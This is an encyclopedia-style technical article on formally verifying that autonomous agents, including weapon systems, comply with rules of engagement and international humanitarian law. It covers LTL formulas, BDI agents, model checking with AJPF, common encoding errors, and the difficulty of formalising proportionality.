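# Formal verification of rules-of-engagement compliance in autonomous agents

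## Rules of engagement, autonomous agents and model checking

Formal verification uses logic and mathematics to prove that a program meets a written specification. Since about 2011, researchers have applied it to the decision-making software aboard autonomous aircraft and robots. They check whether the software follows rules originally written for people: the rules of the air, ethical principles, and the directives that armed forces call rules of engagement (ROE). Most of the published proofs concern civil aircraft. Military systems are harder to verify, and much of the difficulty comes from the nature of ROE.

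### Rules of engagement and the law around them

Commanders use ROE to control when subordinates use force. The chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020) in the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* gives the American definition as "[d]irectives issued by competent military authority" that set the circumstances and limits within which US forces start or continue combat. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes ROE more simply as rules on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. ROE also cover many actions other than firing. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified reference for any country's forces, includes rules on where units may position themselves, when they may board a ship and whether they may jam a signal. ROE do not assign missions or give tactical instructions. They are orders in some countries and only guidance in others.

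International humanitarian law (IHL), which soldiers usually call the law of armed conflict, is separate from ROE. It consists of treaties and custom, is public, and binds every party to an armed conflict. ROE appear nowhere in the Geneva Conventions, as a Cambridge University Press textbook chapter also titled *Rules of Engagement* points out. A government can use ROE to forbid its forces something that IHL allows, but not to permit something that IHL forbids. Governments often choose to be stricter than the law. Some cap incidental harm to civilians below the level the law would tolerate, according to Cole and colleagues, and the Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter gives the example of a government that puts certain targets or weapons off-limits out of concern for world opinion. A unit can therefore break its ROE without breaking the law. A machine that provably follows its ROE acts lawfully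 only if those rules reflect the law correctly and omit nothing important.

ROE also change, sometimes quickly. Cole and colleagues want commanders to review them continuously, and supply standard message formats for requesting, authorising and implementing a change. Changes in policy can also alter them. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, eased restrictions on airstrikes early in his tenure, and the general then directing operations for the Joint Staff said of the 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen that US forces could strike "a much broader set of targets", as reported in the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US when it comes to war*. This happened without any change in IHL. A proof that an agent complies with one month's rules may therefore be worthless the next month.

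Secrecy is another obstacle for researchers. American commands derive the rules for each theatre from the Standing Rules of Engagement, which, according to Just Security, first appeared in 1994. The United States classifies most of the document SECRET. Other countries have similar practices, and ROE for a real operation generally carry the same classification as the operation's plan. Researchers without a clearance can work only from published substitutes, such as the Sanremo handbook or the later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*.

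The substitutes still indicate what a verifier would face. The Sanremo rules come in numbered series, with blanks marked "SPECIFY" where the drafter fills in a range, a weapon or a nationality. A drafter can also mark a rule as "retained", which means it stays inactive until a named commander activates it. This is fairly close to how a programmer would write a rule with parameters.

The default for measures the ROE do not mention is easier to get wrong. Under the Sanremo scheme, commanders must assume they have no authority to take such measures, apart from self-defence. Under the US standing rules, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless someone has restricted it, except for a class of measures that need approval from higher up. The same software, given the same list of rules, would therefore behave quite differently under the two defaults.

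Some of the key terms are also hard to define. US forces may fire in self-defence against "hostile intent", which means the threat of imminent force. Under the American rules, however, imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and whether force is imminent is judged from all the facts known at the time. A formula can contain the term `hostile_intent`, but a person or a system still has to decide when it is true.

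### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three principles of international humanitarian law (IHL) matter most for software that might use force. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) sets them out for weapons that, once activated, select targets and apply force without further human intervention.

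Distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. Once surrender, wounds or sickness puts combatants out of the fight (*hors de combat*), they are protected too. A person can thus gain or lose protection within seconds.

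Proportionality (Article 51) prohibits an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Cole and colleagues warn that in self-defence, "proportional" instead means that the force used does not exceed what the defence requires. People encoding ROE can confuse these two tests.

The duty to take precautions (Article 57) requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians throughout an operation. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must not launch an attack they expect to be disproportionate, and they must cancel or suspend one if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

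Some of these duties are much easier to program than others. The duty to call off an attack has a trigger and a response, which software handles well. Proportionality requires comparing lives with military advantage, and neither has an agreed unit. States also disagree about whether a machine may make such a comparison at all. Boulanin and colleagues describe one camp that reads IHL as concerned only with effects, so that any mix of humans and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful, and another that reads it as requiring evaluation by human beings. If the second camp is right, a proof that the software always compares correctly would not be enough to show compliance.

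### A machine in three parts

Verification research in this field assumes a particular architecture, which Dennis describes in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. Sensors and perception software turn raw data into simple statements such as "there is an obstacle". A decision layer receives these statements as beliefs and chooses what to do. A control system then carries out the choice by continuously adjusting the steering, braking or altitude.

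In an unmanned aircraft, the control system is the autopilot. Once the decision layer has picked a destination, the autopilot can fly there by itself, and the decision layer acts again only when a fault or some other unexpected event requires a new choice. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) assigns a different kind of evidence to each part of such a system: tests in real environments for the hardware, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control system, and formal verification for the decisions.

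The division makes a proof feasible. An aircraft's position and speed vary continuously, so it might meet an effectively infinite number of physical situations. The decision layer rarely receives these continuous values. For example, it gets an on-off alert that fuel has dropped below a threshold rather than a reading of 11.3 per cent. A program that works from a few dozen on-off statements has a finite number of situations to deal with, and a computer may be able to check them all.

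The drawback is that somebody has to write the decision layer by hand, as explicit rules. Many developers would rather train one statistical model to go straight from sensor data to action, and Dennis presents the three-part design as an alternative. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends neural networks for jobs such as recognising objects, where nobody can write the rules down, and explicit rules for the high-level choices. Almost nothing described here would apply to a weapon whose targeting decisions came from a single trained network.

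### An agent that stops for obstacles

Programmers usually write such a decision layer as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. The terms come from psychology but refer to ordinary data structures. A belief is a statement in the program's database, and it may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is currently pursuing. The programmer also supplies plans, each of which specifies the beliefs or goals that trigger it and the actions that follow.

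Dennis's example is a very small agent with two plans. One is to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and the other is to follow a path if it believes there is one. It must obey the rule that whenever it believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. The agent can hold both beliefs, either one alone, or neither, and its behaviour across these four cases depends on which plan takes priority.

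| What the agent believes | "Stop" has priority | "Follow" has priority |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no path | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Obstacle, no path | Stops | Stops |
| Path, no obstacle | Follows the path | Follows the path |
| Obstacle and path | Stops | Follows the path, into the obstacle |

The version on the right has a fault that shows up in only one row. Each plan is sensible on its own. According to Dennis, this is typical of the errors the method finds in practice, where the programmer thought about each event separately but not about two arriving together.

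### Checking every run

Model checking is the automatic version of going through that table. The verifier gives a tool called a model checker a description of the system and a property, which is a logical formula that every run of the system must satisfy. The tool explores all possible runs, and if the property holds in every one, it is proved. If the property fails, the tool reports a counterexample, the exact sequence of events that led to the violation, which the programmer can replay to find the mistake.

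Many applications of model checking use a simplified model of the software. Agent researchers mostly use program model checking, in which the tool executes the real program and models only its environment. A stand-in for the sensors supplies the agent with beliefs at random, and the checker explores both branches wherever a belief could be supplied or withheld.

The number of branches grows fast. Dennis describes a cruise control with four possible inputs: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. That makes 16 combinations each time the car acts, and 4,096 possible sequences after three actions. The check still finishes because different sequences often leave the program in the same state, and the tool does not explore a state twice. The tool explored 4,906 states in about 32 minutes to check one property of this cruise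 control.

Testing runs a system in a sample of situations and checks the results. A decision layer with twenty on-off inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations at any moment. If a fault appears under only one of them, ten thousand random tests will miss it about 99% of the time, but a model checker that completes its search will find it.

An advantage of tests is that they can involve the actual machine. A proof holds for a model of the surroundings, and the model can be wrong, a problem that Luckcuck calls the reality gap. Even crude simulation can expose many faults. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found during a robot's field test, and accordingly recommends using formal and informal methods together. Software engineers also distinguish verification (did we build the product right?)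 from validation (did we build the right product?). Model checking does only verification, so if a lawyer and a programmer have misunderstood each other about what a rule means, the tool will prove the wrong property.

The proofs in all of this work cover only what the agent does given its beliefs. Fisher and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that nobody will ever have an exact model of the world, so a proof about real outcomes would rest on a description that is wrong somewhere. They also argue that people already judge one another in roughly this way, since we consider a person to be acting safely if they take all the available information into account and competently choose the safest option. The method can distinguish a machine that knowingly does something dangerous from one that was misinformed.

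The comparison with a person works fairly well for a pilot but less well for targeting, because under Article 57 it matters how the attacker formed the belief. Someone who skips a feasible check has breached the duty to verify, even if the belief is sincere. A programmer can build part of that duty into the agent, for instance by requiring a second sensor reading before any decision to fire, and a model checker can then confirm that the agent never omits the step.

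### Where the work came from

The tools came out of computer science in the 2000s and had no particular connection to weapons. Bordini, Fisher, Visser and Wooldridge published a method for model checking agent programs in 2006. Two years later, Dennis and Farwer introduced Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification. AJPF, a checker for BDI languages, followed. From 2011, a group at the University of Liverpool used these tools on a simulated unmanned aircraft, and by 2013 it had also verified agents for a search-and-rescue robot and a satellite. Separate research linked to the US Navy checks military mission plans.

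The Liverpool group had good reasons to choose civil aviation. British regulators required unmanned aircraft to be equivalent to manned ones, and although Fisher and colleagues concede that "human equivalence" is hard to specify, existing documents already described how a good pilot behaves. The Rules of the Air are numbered and public, so anyone can check a formula against the original wording. The group used a very small subset, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right.

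The work also had a use in certification. Before an aircraft may fly, the applicant must give an authority evidence that it is safe. For manned aircraft, that evidence usually rests on the assumption that pilots who have the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. This assumption is unnecessary for an agent, because the verifier can examine every choice the program might make.

Hardly any of this carries over to ROE. They change with the mission and are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot compare the formula with the text. The nearest military equivalent to certification is the weapons review, a state's own legal examination of a new weapon, but it has a different purpose. The civil proofs are good evidence that the technique works on short, stable rules about observable situations. Some ROE fit that description, such as "Do not cross this line", but a rule that depends on hostile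 intent does not.

### The verifier's sequence of steps

Fisher and colleagues describe their own method in four steps. With the drafting of the rules added at the front, and the later military and operational work at the end, the whole job looks like this:

1. Write each rule as a logical formula, and have someone with authority over the rule confirm the reading.
2. Program the decision layer, and list every input it can receive and every command it can send.
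3. Decide which rule gives way when every available option breaks one.
4. Run the model checker over all combinations of inputs, and use the counterexamples to correct the program or the formula.
5. Check the plan for the particular mission before launch.
6. Write down what the proof assumes about sensors, controls and surroundings, and support each assumption with tests or analysis.
7. Monitor the rules and the assumptions while the system operates.
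8. Give the reviewer the formulas, the results and the assumptions together.
9. Return to step 1 when the rules change, to step 2 when the program changes, and to step 6 when new facts about the surroundings come to light.

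## Turning a written rule into a logical formula

Written rules rely heavily on the reader's common sense, so anyone who turns one into a formula has to state what the rule leaves out. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues wrote formulas for an agent flying a simulated civil aircraft. One requirement is that the aircraft stops trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete. They concede that this is almost too obvious to tell a human commander. ROE rely on the same kind of unwritten understanding. Drafters don't add that permission to attack a truck excludes the ambulance parked behind it, but a formula that mentions only "authorisation" does not distinguish between the two.

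### The operators

Verifiers in this field mostly write properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states, such as a run of a program. AJPF adds operators for what the agent believes, wants, intends and does, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines them exactly.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬p, p ∧ q, p ∨ q, p → q | Not p; p and q; p or q; if p then q |
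| □p | Always p: p is true now and in every later state |
| ◇p | Eventually p: p is true now or in some later state |
| p U q | p until q: p stays true until q becomes true, and q does become true |
| p R q | p releases q: q stays true up to and including the moment p becomes true, and for ever if p never does |
| B p | The agent believes p |
| G p | The agent has the goal p |
| I p | The agent has the goal p and has selected a plan to achieve it |
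| A p | The most recent action to change the environment was p, and the agent took it |

The statement after B, G, I or A must be simple and about named things, such as `at(robot, square3)`. The language does not allow "not" inside a belief, and "for every" is only shorthand for a list. To check that a rescue robot visits every square of a three-by-three grid, the verifier needs a formula with nine separate statements.

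Many rules fit one of two patterns. A prohibition usually becomes "always, if the agent does this, then that condition holds". A duty to react becomes □(p → ◇q), meaning that whenever p happens, q eventually follows. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes this response pattern as very common. But "eventually" has no deadline, so an agent that obeys a cease-fire order an hour late still satisfies the formula. The paper also surveys logics that attach time limits to the operators. AJPF's language has no such limits, so a programmer who needs a deadline has to express it as a belief, such as that a timer has run out.

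Everyday words can also mislead. Take the order "hold fire until the commander authorises engagement". The obvious translation uses U:

```
¬A fire  U  B authorised
```

But U requires the authorisation to arrive at some point. If it never does, an agent that correctly holds its fire for the whole mission violates the formula. The right operator is R:

```
B authorised  R  ¬A fire
```

This allows for a run in which the commander never gives the order.

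### From the Rules of the Air to formulas

The British Rules of the Air forbid an aircraft to taxi at an aerodrome without permission from the person in charge or from air traffic control. Webster and colleagues turn this one rule into three formulas:

```
□(B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven)
□(B lineUp  → B lineUpClearanceGiven)
□(B takeOff → B takeOffClearanceGiven)
```

In words, the agent never believes it is taxiing, lining up on the runway or taking off unless it also believes it has clearance for that action. The formulas leave out who gave the clearance and which part of the airfield it covers. Webster and colleagues assume that the route planner produces only routes for which the aircraft has clearance, and that the flight control system will not turn a plan to taxi into a take-off.

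With the rules on collisions, the translation went the other way, from three rules to one formula. One is the head-on rule, under which each aircraft must "alter its course to the right". Another makes the commander responsible for taking "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even when air traffic control has cleared the flight. A further rule forbids flying so close to another aircraft that there is a danger of collision. All of them became:

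```
□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))
```

Whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it is in the emergency-avoid phase. The rules reduce to this one because the agent can only change the flight phase, and other components do the rest.

| Words the formula drops | What Webster and colleagues rely on instead |
|---|---|
| "to the right" | The planner computes an avoidance route that turns right |
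| "all possible measures" | By design, changing the flight phase is the only thing the agent can do |
| "danger of collision" | The sensor detects every intruder and notifies the agent, and the planner picks routes that avoid other aircraft |
| The turn itself | The flight control system follows the planned route |

The same proof of this formula would hold for an aircraft whose planner always turned left. Webster and colleagues print their assumptions under each formula, so this is not a fault in their work, but the result can mislead readers when it is quoted without those assumptions. Anyone who formalises ROE should keep a table like this one for every rule, because another engineer has to show by other means that each entry in the right-hand column holds.

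A formula can also be stricter than the rule it translates. Another Rule of the Air prohibits, roughly, an aircraft from setting off if it cannot contact its destination by radio and the weather reports for that aerodrome are bad. Under the formula, an aircraft that believes these conditions hold while it waits at the ramp must *always* stay there, even after the weather clears. For a civil aircraft this means a cancelled flight, but a firing restriction that could never lift would be more serious for the troops relying on the weapon.

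Webster and colleagues encoded one rule, which forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, in two versions that express different properties. The first requires the agent to eventually enter the emergency-avoid phase if the sensor raises a 500-foot alert during flight, so an aircraft that reacts too late would still satisfy it. The second is □¬B separationUnsafe, which means the agent never believes that separation is unsafe. The agent acquires that belief exactly when the distance to the other aircraft falls below 500 feet. This version is much closer to the rule, but it needs an environment model that includes positions and speeds, and the model they built contained a single intruder approaching head-on. Both versions omit the rule's exception for aircraft with written permission from the aviation authority.

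All this covers a few sentences from a document that Sogokon and colleagues count at about 15,000 words. They think formalising all of it would be impractical. They also point out that some aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do, and that nobody can currently write these as formulas. The law of war has a similar standard, that of the reasonable commander.

### A weapons rule, worked through

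The following clause is an invention for the purpose of illustration and comes from no real ROE:

> The system may release a weapon against an object only if it believes that the object is a hostile military object, that authorisation to engage it is current, and that no protected site is near.

For an object labelled `o1`, the formula is:

```
□(A release(o1) → (B hostile_military(o1) ∧ B authorised(o1) ∧ B clear(o1)))
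```

Here `clear(o1)` means that a search of the area around the object has found no hospital, place of worship or other protected site. The formula has the same form as three that Webster and colleagues proved for their aircraft. Those formulas require the agent to hold a belief about its fuel level when it orders the start of a taxi, cruise or approach route.

"Only if" puts the release to the left of the arrow and the conditions to the right. If the arrow were reversed, the formula would mean that whenever the conditions hold, the agent has just fired, which turns a permission into a duty to shoot. The formula also needs definitions that only a person with authority over the rule can give, namely how many metres count as "near" and what makes an authorisation lapse.

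#### The silent sensor

The last condition is not equivalent to `¬B protected_near(o1)`, the shorter version many programmers would write because it looks the same. The shorter version requires only that the agent does not believe a protected site is near, so an agent that has never looked for a hospital satisfies it. Agent languages such as Gwendolen make the closed-world assumption, which treats whatever the agent does not believe as false, so this agent would proceed as if there were no hospital.

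| What happened | Beliefs in the database | `¬B protected_near(o1)` | `B clear(o1)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found a protected site | `protected_near(o1)` | False | False |
| The search finished and found none | `clear(o1)` | True | True |
| The sensor failed, or nobody ran the search | Neither | **True** | False |
| An old search found none, a new one found a site | Both | False | **True** |

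In the third row, the shorter condition allows the weapon to be used when the sensor is broken. AJPF's language does not allow `B ¬protected_near(o1)`, so the programmer has to create a positive belief like `clear(o1)` and add it only when a search finishes. The last row shows that `clear(o1)` can also fail, because it stays in the database until the program deletes it. The safest formula therefore requires both conditions.

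The mistake also reverses a legal presumption. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, but an agent that knows nothing about the person satisfies `¬B civilian(x)`.

To catch the error, the verifier should include runs in which the sensor reports nothing and confirm that the agent does not fire. If the program contains the shorter condition and the formula contains the longer one, the model checker will produce a counterexample. If both contain the shorter one, the check will pass despite the error, which is a good reason to have different people write the program and the formula.

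#### A condition that never arises

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an agent that never fires satisfies the whole clause, even if the clause contains mistakes. This can easily happen by accident. In the rescue-robot example, the robot's belief that it can see a human comes only from its sensors. Unless the verifier's stand-in for the sensors supplies that belief, the check covers only the robot's behaviour when it sees nobody. Likewise, if the stand-in never supplies `hostile_military(o1)`, the agent doesn't fire in any run, and the proof doesn't show whether it would follow the rule when it did fire.

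The test is to ask the model checker for something that ought to be false:

```
□¬A release(o1)
```

This means that the agent never fires at `o1`. The check should fail, and the counterexample will be a run in which the agent does fire. The verifier can read that run to see whether the agent was right to fire. The check of `□¬B protected_near(o1)` should also fail. If it holds, no run included a hospital beside the target.

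#### Authorisation for the wrong object

Leaving out a name does more damage than leaving out a condition, because the formula still looks complete:

```
□(A release(o2) → (B hostile_military(o2) ∧ B authorised ∧ B clear(o2)))
```

Here `authorised` does not specify an object, so the formula holds even if a commander approves an attack on `o1` and the agent fires at `o2`. Since AJPF's "for every" is shorthand for a list, the correct version needs a separate formula for each object, with that object's label in every position.

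An environment model with only one object can't reveal whether a formula wrongly accepts authorisation for one object as authorisation for another. The model needs at least two objects, with authorisation arriving for one but not the other. Another useful test is to delete the object's name from the authorisation condition in a copy of the agent's program and run the check again. If the formula still holds for the broken copy, the formula is wrong.

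#### An action that lingers

The A operator can produce false alarms. Webster and colleagues gloss it as "agent a does" something, but its exact definition refers to the *last* action that changed the environment. Suppose the agent fires lawfully, and half a minute later the authorisation expires and the agent deletes its belief that it is authorised. If it has done nothing else in the meantime, its last action is still firing, so the formula is now false and the model checker reports a violation that never took place. One remedy is to make the agent take another action, such as transmitting a report that it fired, before it accepts any new information. Developers may be tempted instead to weaken the formula until the alarm goes away.

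Lawyers are unlikely to spot these errors in a symbolic formula. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating verified formulas back into ordinary language, so that people without training in formal methods can compare them with the requirements. This is a good idea if the translation is literal. A literal translation of the formula with the silent-sensor error would read "the system may fire if it has no report of a hospital nearby", and most military lawyers would object at once.

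### Obligation, permission and Arkin's governor

LTL describes what happens in a run but has no operator for what an agent ought to do or may do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argue that this makes LTL unsuitable, on its own, for reasoning about duties. In temporal logic, □p ("always p") implies p, so if □ meant "it is obligatory that", every duty would be fulfilled. "Always p" and "not p" together also imply every statement, so the logic gives no guidance on what an agent is obliged to do after it has broken a rule.

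The first complaint barely affects the method described here, because nobody using AJPF reads □ as "obligatory". The obligation lies outside the formula, in the decision to check it. The second matters more for ROE, which often contain fallback duties, such as a duty to leave and report after crossing a line that the agent was forbidden to cross. A verifier can write the prohibition and the fallback as two formulas, but must then keep track of how they relate. If the agent provably never crosses the line, the fallback formula holds only because its condition is never met.

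Deontic logic, which philosophers developed for norms, has operators for obligation. In the version that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopt, the future is a branching tree, and every complete branch has a value. Choosing an action cuts off some branches. One action beats another if it does better whatever everyone else does, and an action is optimal if no other action beats it. The agent ought to bring about a result if every optimal action guarantees it. To find what the agent ought to do after a breach, one discards the branches without the breach and repeats the calculation. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example, a car ought to stay behind a slower one rather than risk a head-on collision, but once it has pulled out, it ought to return to its lane. They also give an algorithm for model checking such obligations.

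The logic is hard to apply to a weapon because someone must first assign a value to every branch, which means putting numbers on lives and military advantage. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also assume, for simplicity, that all the agents share a common goal, which is reasonable for cars trying not to collide but hardly for opposing forces.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, chose a simpler format for the "ethical governor", a prototype from the late 2000s. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, counts Arkin's work among the first in-depth attempts to build ethical control into autonomous weapons. The governor sits between the control software and the weapons and blocks any lethal action that fails its constraints. Each constraint is a record with several fields: whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, whether it comes from the law of war or from ROE, a short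 and a full description in English, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical condition. The condition protecting cultural property reads:

```
TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark
```

The governor stops the attack if any active prohibition is true. If none is, at least one obligation must be true before any weapon fires. The governor then searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage.

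For record-keeping, this format is better than a bare formula because it keeps the English text with the logic, and its on-off switch suits ROE that a commander can activate mid-operation. The logic itself is weaker. It has no operators for time, so "warn before firing" has to be reduced to a statement such as `WarningGiven`. It also has no category for actions that are permitted but not required. The governor fires only when a rule obliges it to, whereas many real ROE only permit force. The landmark prohibition applies only when something has reported a landmark, so it is open to the silent-sensor error, at least if the software treats missing reports as false. A verifier could sensibly use the record format and put an LTL formula in its condition field.

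Arkin still thinks logic can represent the law of war. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe it as a set of prohibitions, permissions and obligations that deontic logic, for instance, can formalise. Their current project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, gives weapons a readiness score. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means it minimally complies with the law. A military lawyer defines minimal compliance, so the legal threshold still depends on a person's judgement.

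### Can a formula hold the law of war?

The conditions in the invented clause all have yes-or-no answers once somebody has defined the terms. Much of the law that ROE must respect requires judgments of degree instead. Proportionality depends on what counts as "excessive", and the presumption of civilian status depends on how much uncertainty amounts to "doubt".

Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that the law of war ranges from rules so concrete that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them to rules that are very abstract. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. This rule is very restrictive if the standard of reasonableness is high and restricts almost nothing if it is low. Schieman concludes that its entire effect depends on the word "reasonable", whose meaning may vary from community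 to community. Legal rules also affect one another, so a programmer cannot simply encode them one at a time. Schieman does not consider these difficulties insurmountable, and treats whether they can be overcome as an empirical question.

Engineers and researchers have already given exact meanings to vague words in traffic rules. Drivers have to take "reasonable care", and the company Mobileye defined that phrase precisely, including minimum distances between vehicles. Researchers formalising German traffic law did the same for "endangered" in a rule about overtaking. Sogokon and colleagues, who describe both cases, also report the criticism that Mobileye's rules focus on ensuring that the car does not *cause* an accident, which is different from avoiding accidents. A vague word can always go into a formula once someone decides what it means, but that person may lack the authority to decide,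 or may decide badly.

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, attempt this for proportionality itself. Their design scores each possible attack for expected military advantage, *MA*, and for the welfare of civilians, *Civ*, which falls as harm rises. With a coefficient *p* marking the limit of what is excessive, an attack passes if

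```
MA ≤ p × Civ
```

The formula as printed reverses the rule. If two attacks do the same harm to civilians, the one with the greater military advantage is more likely to fail the test. This is probably a slip, because the paper's separate test for minimising harm multiplies the two scores and so rewards advantage. But a model checker given this formula could prove perfect compliance with a rule that nobody holds. A simple check would expose the error by taking an attack that passes, increasing its advantage without changing the harm, and seeing whether it still passes.

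Reversing the sign would not solve the main difficulty, which Zurek and colleagues locate in the scoring rather than the comparison. Every commander prefers five civilian deaths to ten. It is much less clear whether destroying a museum is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside, and equally reasonable commanders may disagree about whether to attack an enemy headquarters meeting in either building. The law allows this disagreement because it requires only that the judgment not be unreasonable, but a formula needs a single number. One option Zurek and colleagues give is to leave the scoring to a commander.

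Nallur is blunter and holds that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportional. Arkin's prototype did produce an answer, but it came from a table of hypothetical values that set the acceptable level of collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity. In one simulation, which Arkin and colleagues reuse in their recent paper, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and whether that was proportionate depended on the table. The prototype handled "doubt" similarly. Its perception system attached a degree of certainty to each target, and somebody set the threshold before the mission.

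The objection is right about proportionality, at least for now, because a formula can only apply a proportionality judgment that someone has already made. Verifiers still have some ways to proceed, but all of them have serious drawbacks.

Engineers can choose to encode only the clauses with precise limits, such as a boundary line, an expiry time or a list of sites that are off-limits. The proofs would then be as good as those for the Rules of the Air, but they would cover fewer of the rules. The duty of proportionality applies to every attack whether or not anyone has encoded it, so a commander has to meet it in some other way, perhaps before launch, using facts that may have changed by the time the weapon fires. In the design by Zurek and colleagues, a commander can hand some legal tests to the machine and keep the rest. Engineers must then state plainly which tests the proof leaves out.

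Another option is to replace the judgment with a stricter proxy, such as the numerical limits that armed forces already use. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, takes its threshold for acceptable civilian harm from one in US practice, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. Such a number is easy to put into a formula, but it is not always stricter than the law. With a limit of five, an attack expected to kill two civilians passes even if the target has almost no military value and the deaths would plainly be excessive. Only a limit of zero, covering damage to civilian property as well as casualties, is stricter in every case, because if the attacker expects no civilian harm, the expected harm cannot be excessive. With a zero limit, the agent will refuse many attacks that the law allows, and commanders under pressure may want the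 number raised. The agent must also establish that it expects no harm, and a lack of information about civilians is not enough to do so.

Finally, the rule can require a human decision:

```
□(A release(o1) → B human_judged_proportionate(o1))
```

A model checker can prove this as easily as the rule about taxi clearance. If the states that read IHL as requiring evaluation by human beings are right, this is also the only one of these options that lets the weapon attack when it expects civilian harm. But the proof shows only that the agent believed somebody had approved the attack, not that the person had good information or enough time, or that the approval still fitted the situation when the weapon fired. Requiring approval also removes much of the reason for making the weapon autonomous. The agent has to hold its fire when the radio link fails, so an enemy who can jam the link can stop it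 from attacking.

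## Programming the decision layer and checking every run

Once a rule is written as a formula, the verifier needs a program to check against it. In the Liverpool work, that program is an agent written in Gwendolen, a language in which agents consist mostly of plans.

### Plans and the reasoning cycle

Every plan has three parts:

```
event : guard <- deeds
```

The event sets the plan off. It is usually the arrival or loss of a belief, or the arrival of a goal. The guard lists what must be true of the agent's beliefs and goals before the plan can start. The deeds are the things the agent then does, in order: act, send a message, add or delete a belief, take on a further goal. Here, slightly simplified, is a plan that Webster and colleagues wrote for their simulated aircraft:

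```
+!missionComplete : {B flightPhase(unknown), ¬B connectionOk}
    <- send(env, connect);
```

The sign `+!` marks a new goal. When the agent takes on the goal of completing its mission, believes that its flight phase is unknown and does not believe that it has a connection, it sends a request to connect. The last condition relies on the closed-world assumption, which is harmless here because an agent that doesn't know whether it is connected should try to connect. The same kind of condition would be the silent-sensor error in the guard of a plan that fires a weapon.

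The agent applies its plans in a loop called the reasoning cycle. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, supply a general kit from which each language builds its own cycle, and the order of the stages varies. A typical cycle runs as follows:

1. The agent takes in new perceptions and messages and updates its beliefs.
2. It selects one intention to work on. In the program, an intention is a stack of deeds still to do, stored with the event that led to them.
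3. If that event has no deeds yet, the agent collects all the plans whose event matches and whose guard holds, and picks one.
4. It carries out the top deed on the stack and starts again.

The third stage picks the first plan on the list by default. If two plans have overlapping guards, swapping their order in the file can therefore change what the agent does. This is easy to miss when reading the code, but model checkers are good at finding it.

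### What AJPF does with the program

AJPF searches for a run that breaks the rule, so it first negates the property. For the invented weapons clause, the negation is that at some point the agent has just released a weapon at `o1` while lacking at least one of the three required beliefs. AJPF turns this into a Büchi automaton, an abstract machine that reads a run state by state and can handle runs that never end. The automaton for this clause needs only two states. It stays in the first until it reads an unlawful release, then moves to the second and stays there, which makes the run a counterexample.

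Properties containing "eventually" are checked differently, because no single moment in a run can show a violation. If the rule is that the agent must eventually stop after a cease-fire order, a violation is a run in which the order arrives, the agent carries on, and the program returns to an earlier state without the agent having stopped, so it could repeat the loop forever. The tool can find such violations because the program has finitely many states, so every endless run must repeat one.

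The agent itself runs inside the checker. AJPF is an extension of Java PathFinder (JPF), which NASA's Ames Research Center developed for checking Java programs. Java programs normally run on software called a virtual machine. JPF has its own virtual machine, which can save a program's complete state and return to it later. The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program, so the agent runs on the interpreter, the interpreter on JPF, and JPF on an ordinary Java virtual machine. These layers explain most of AJPF's slowness.

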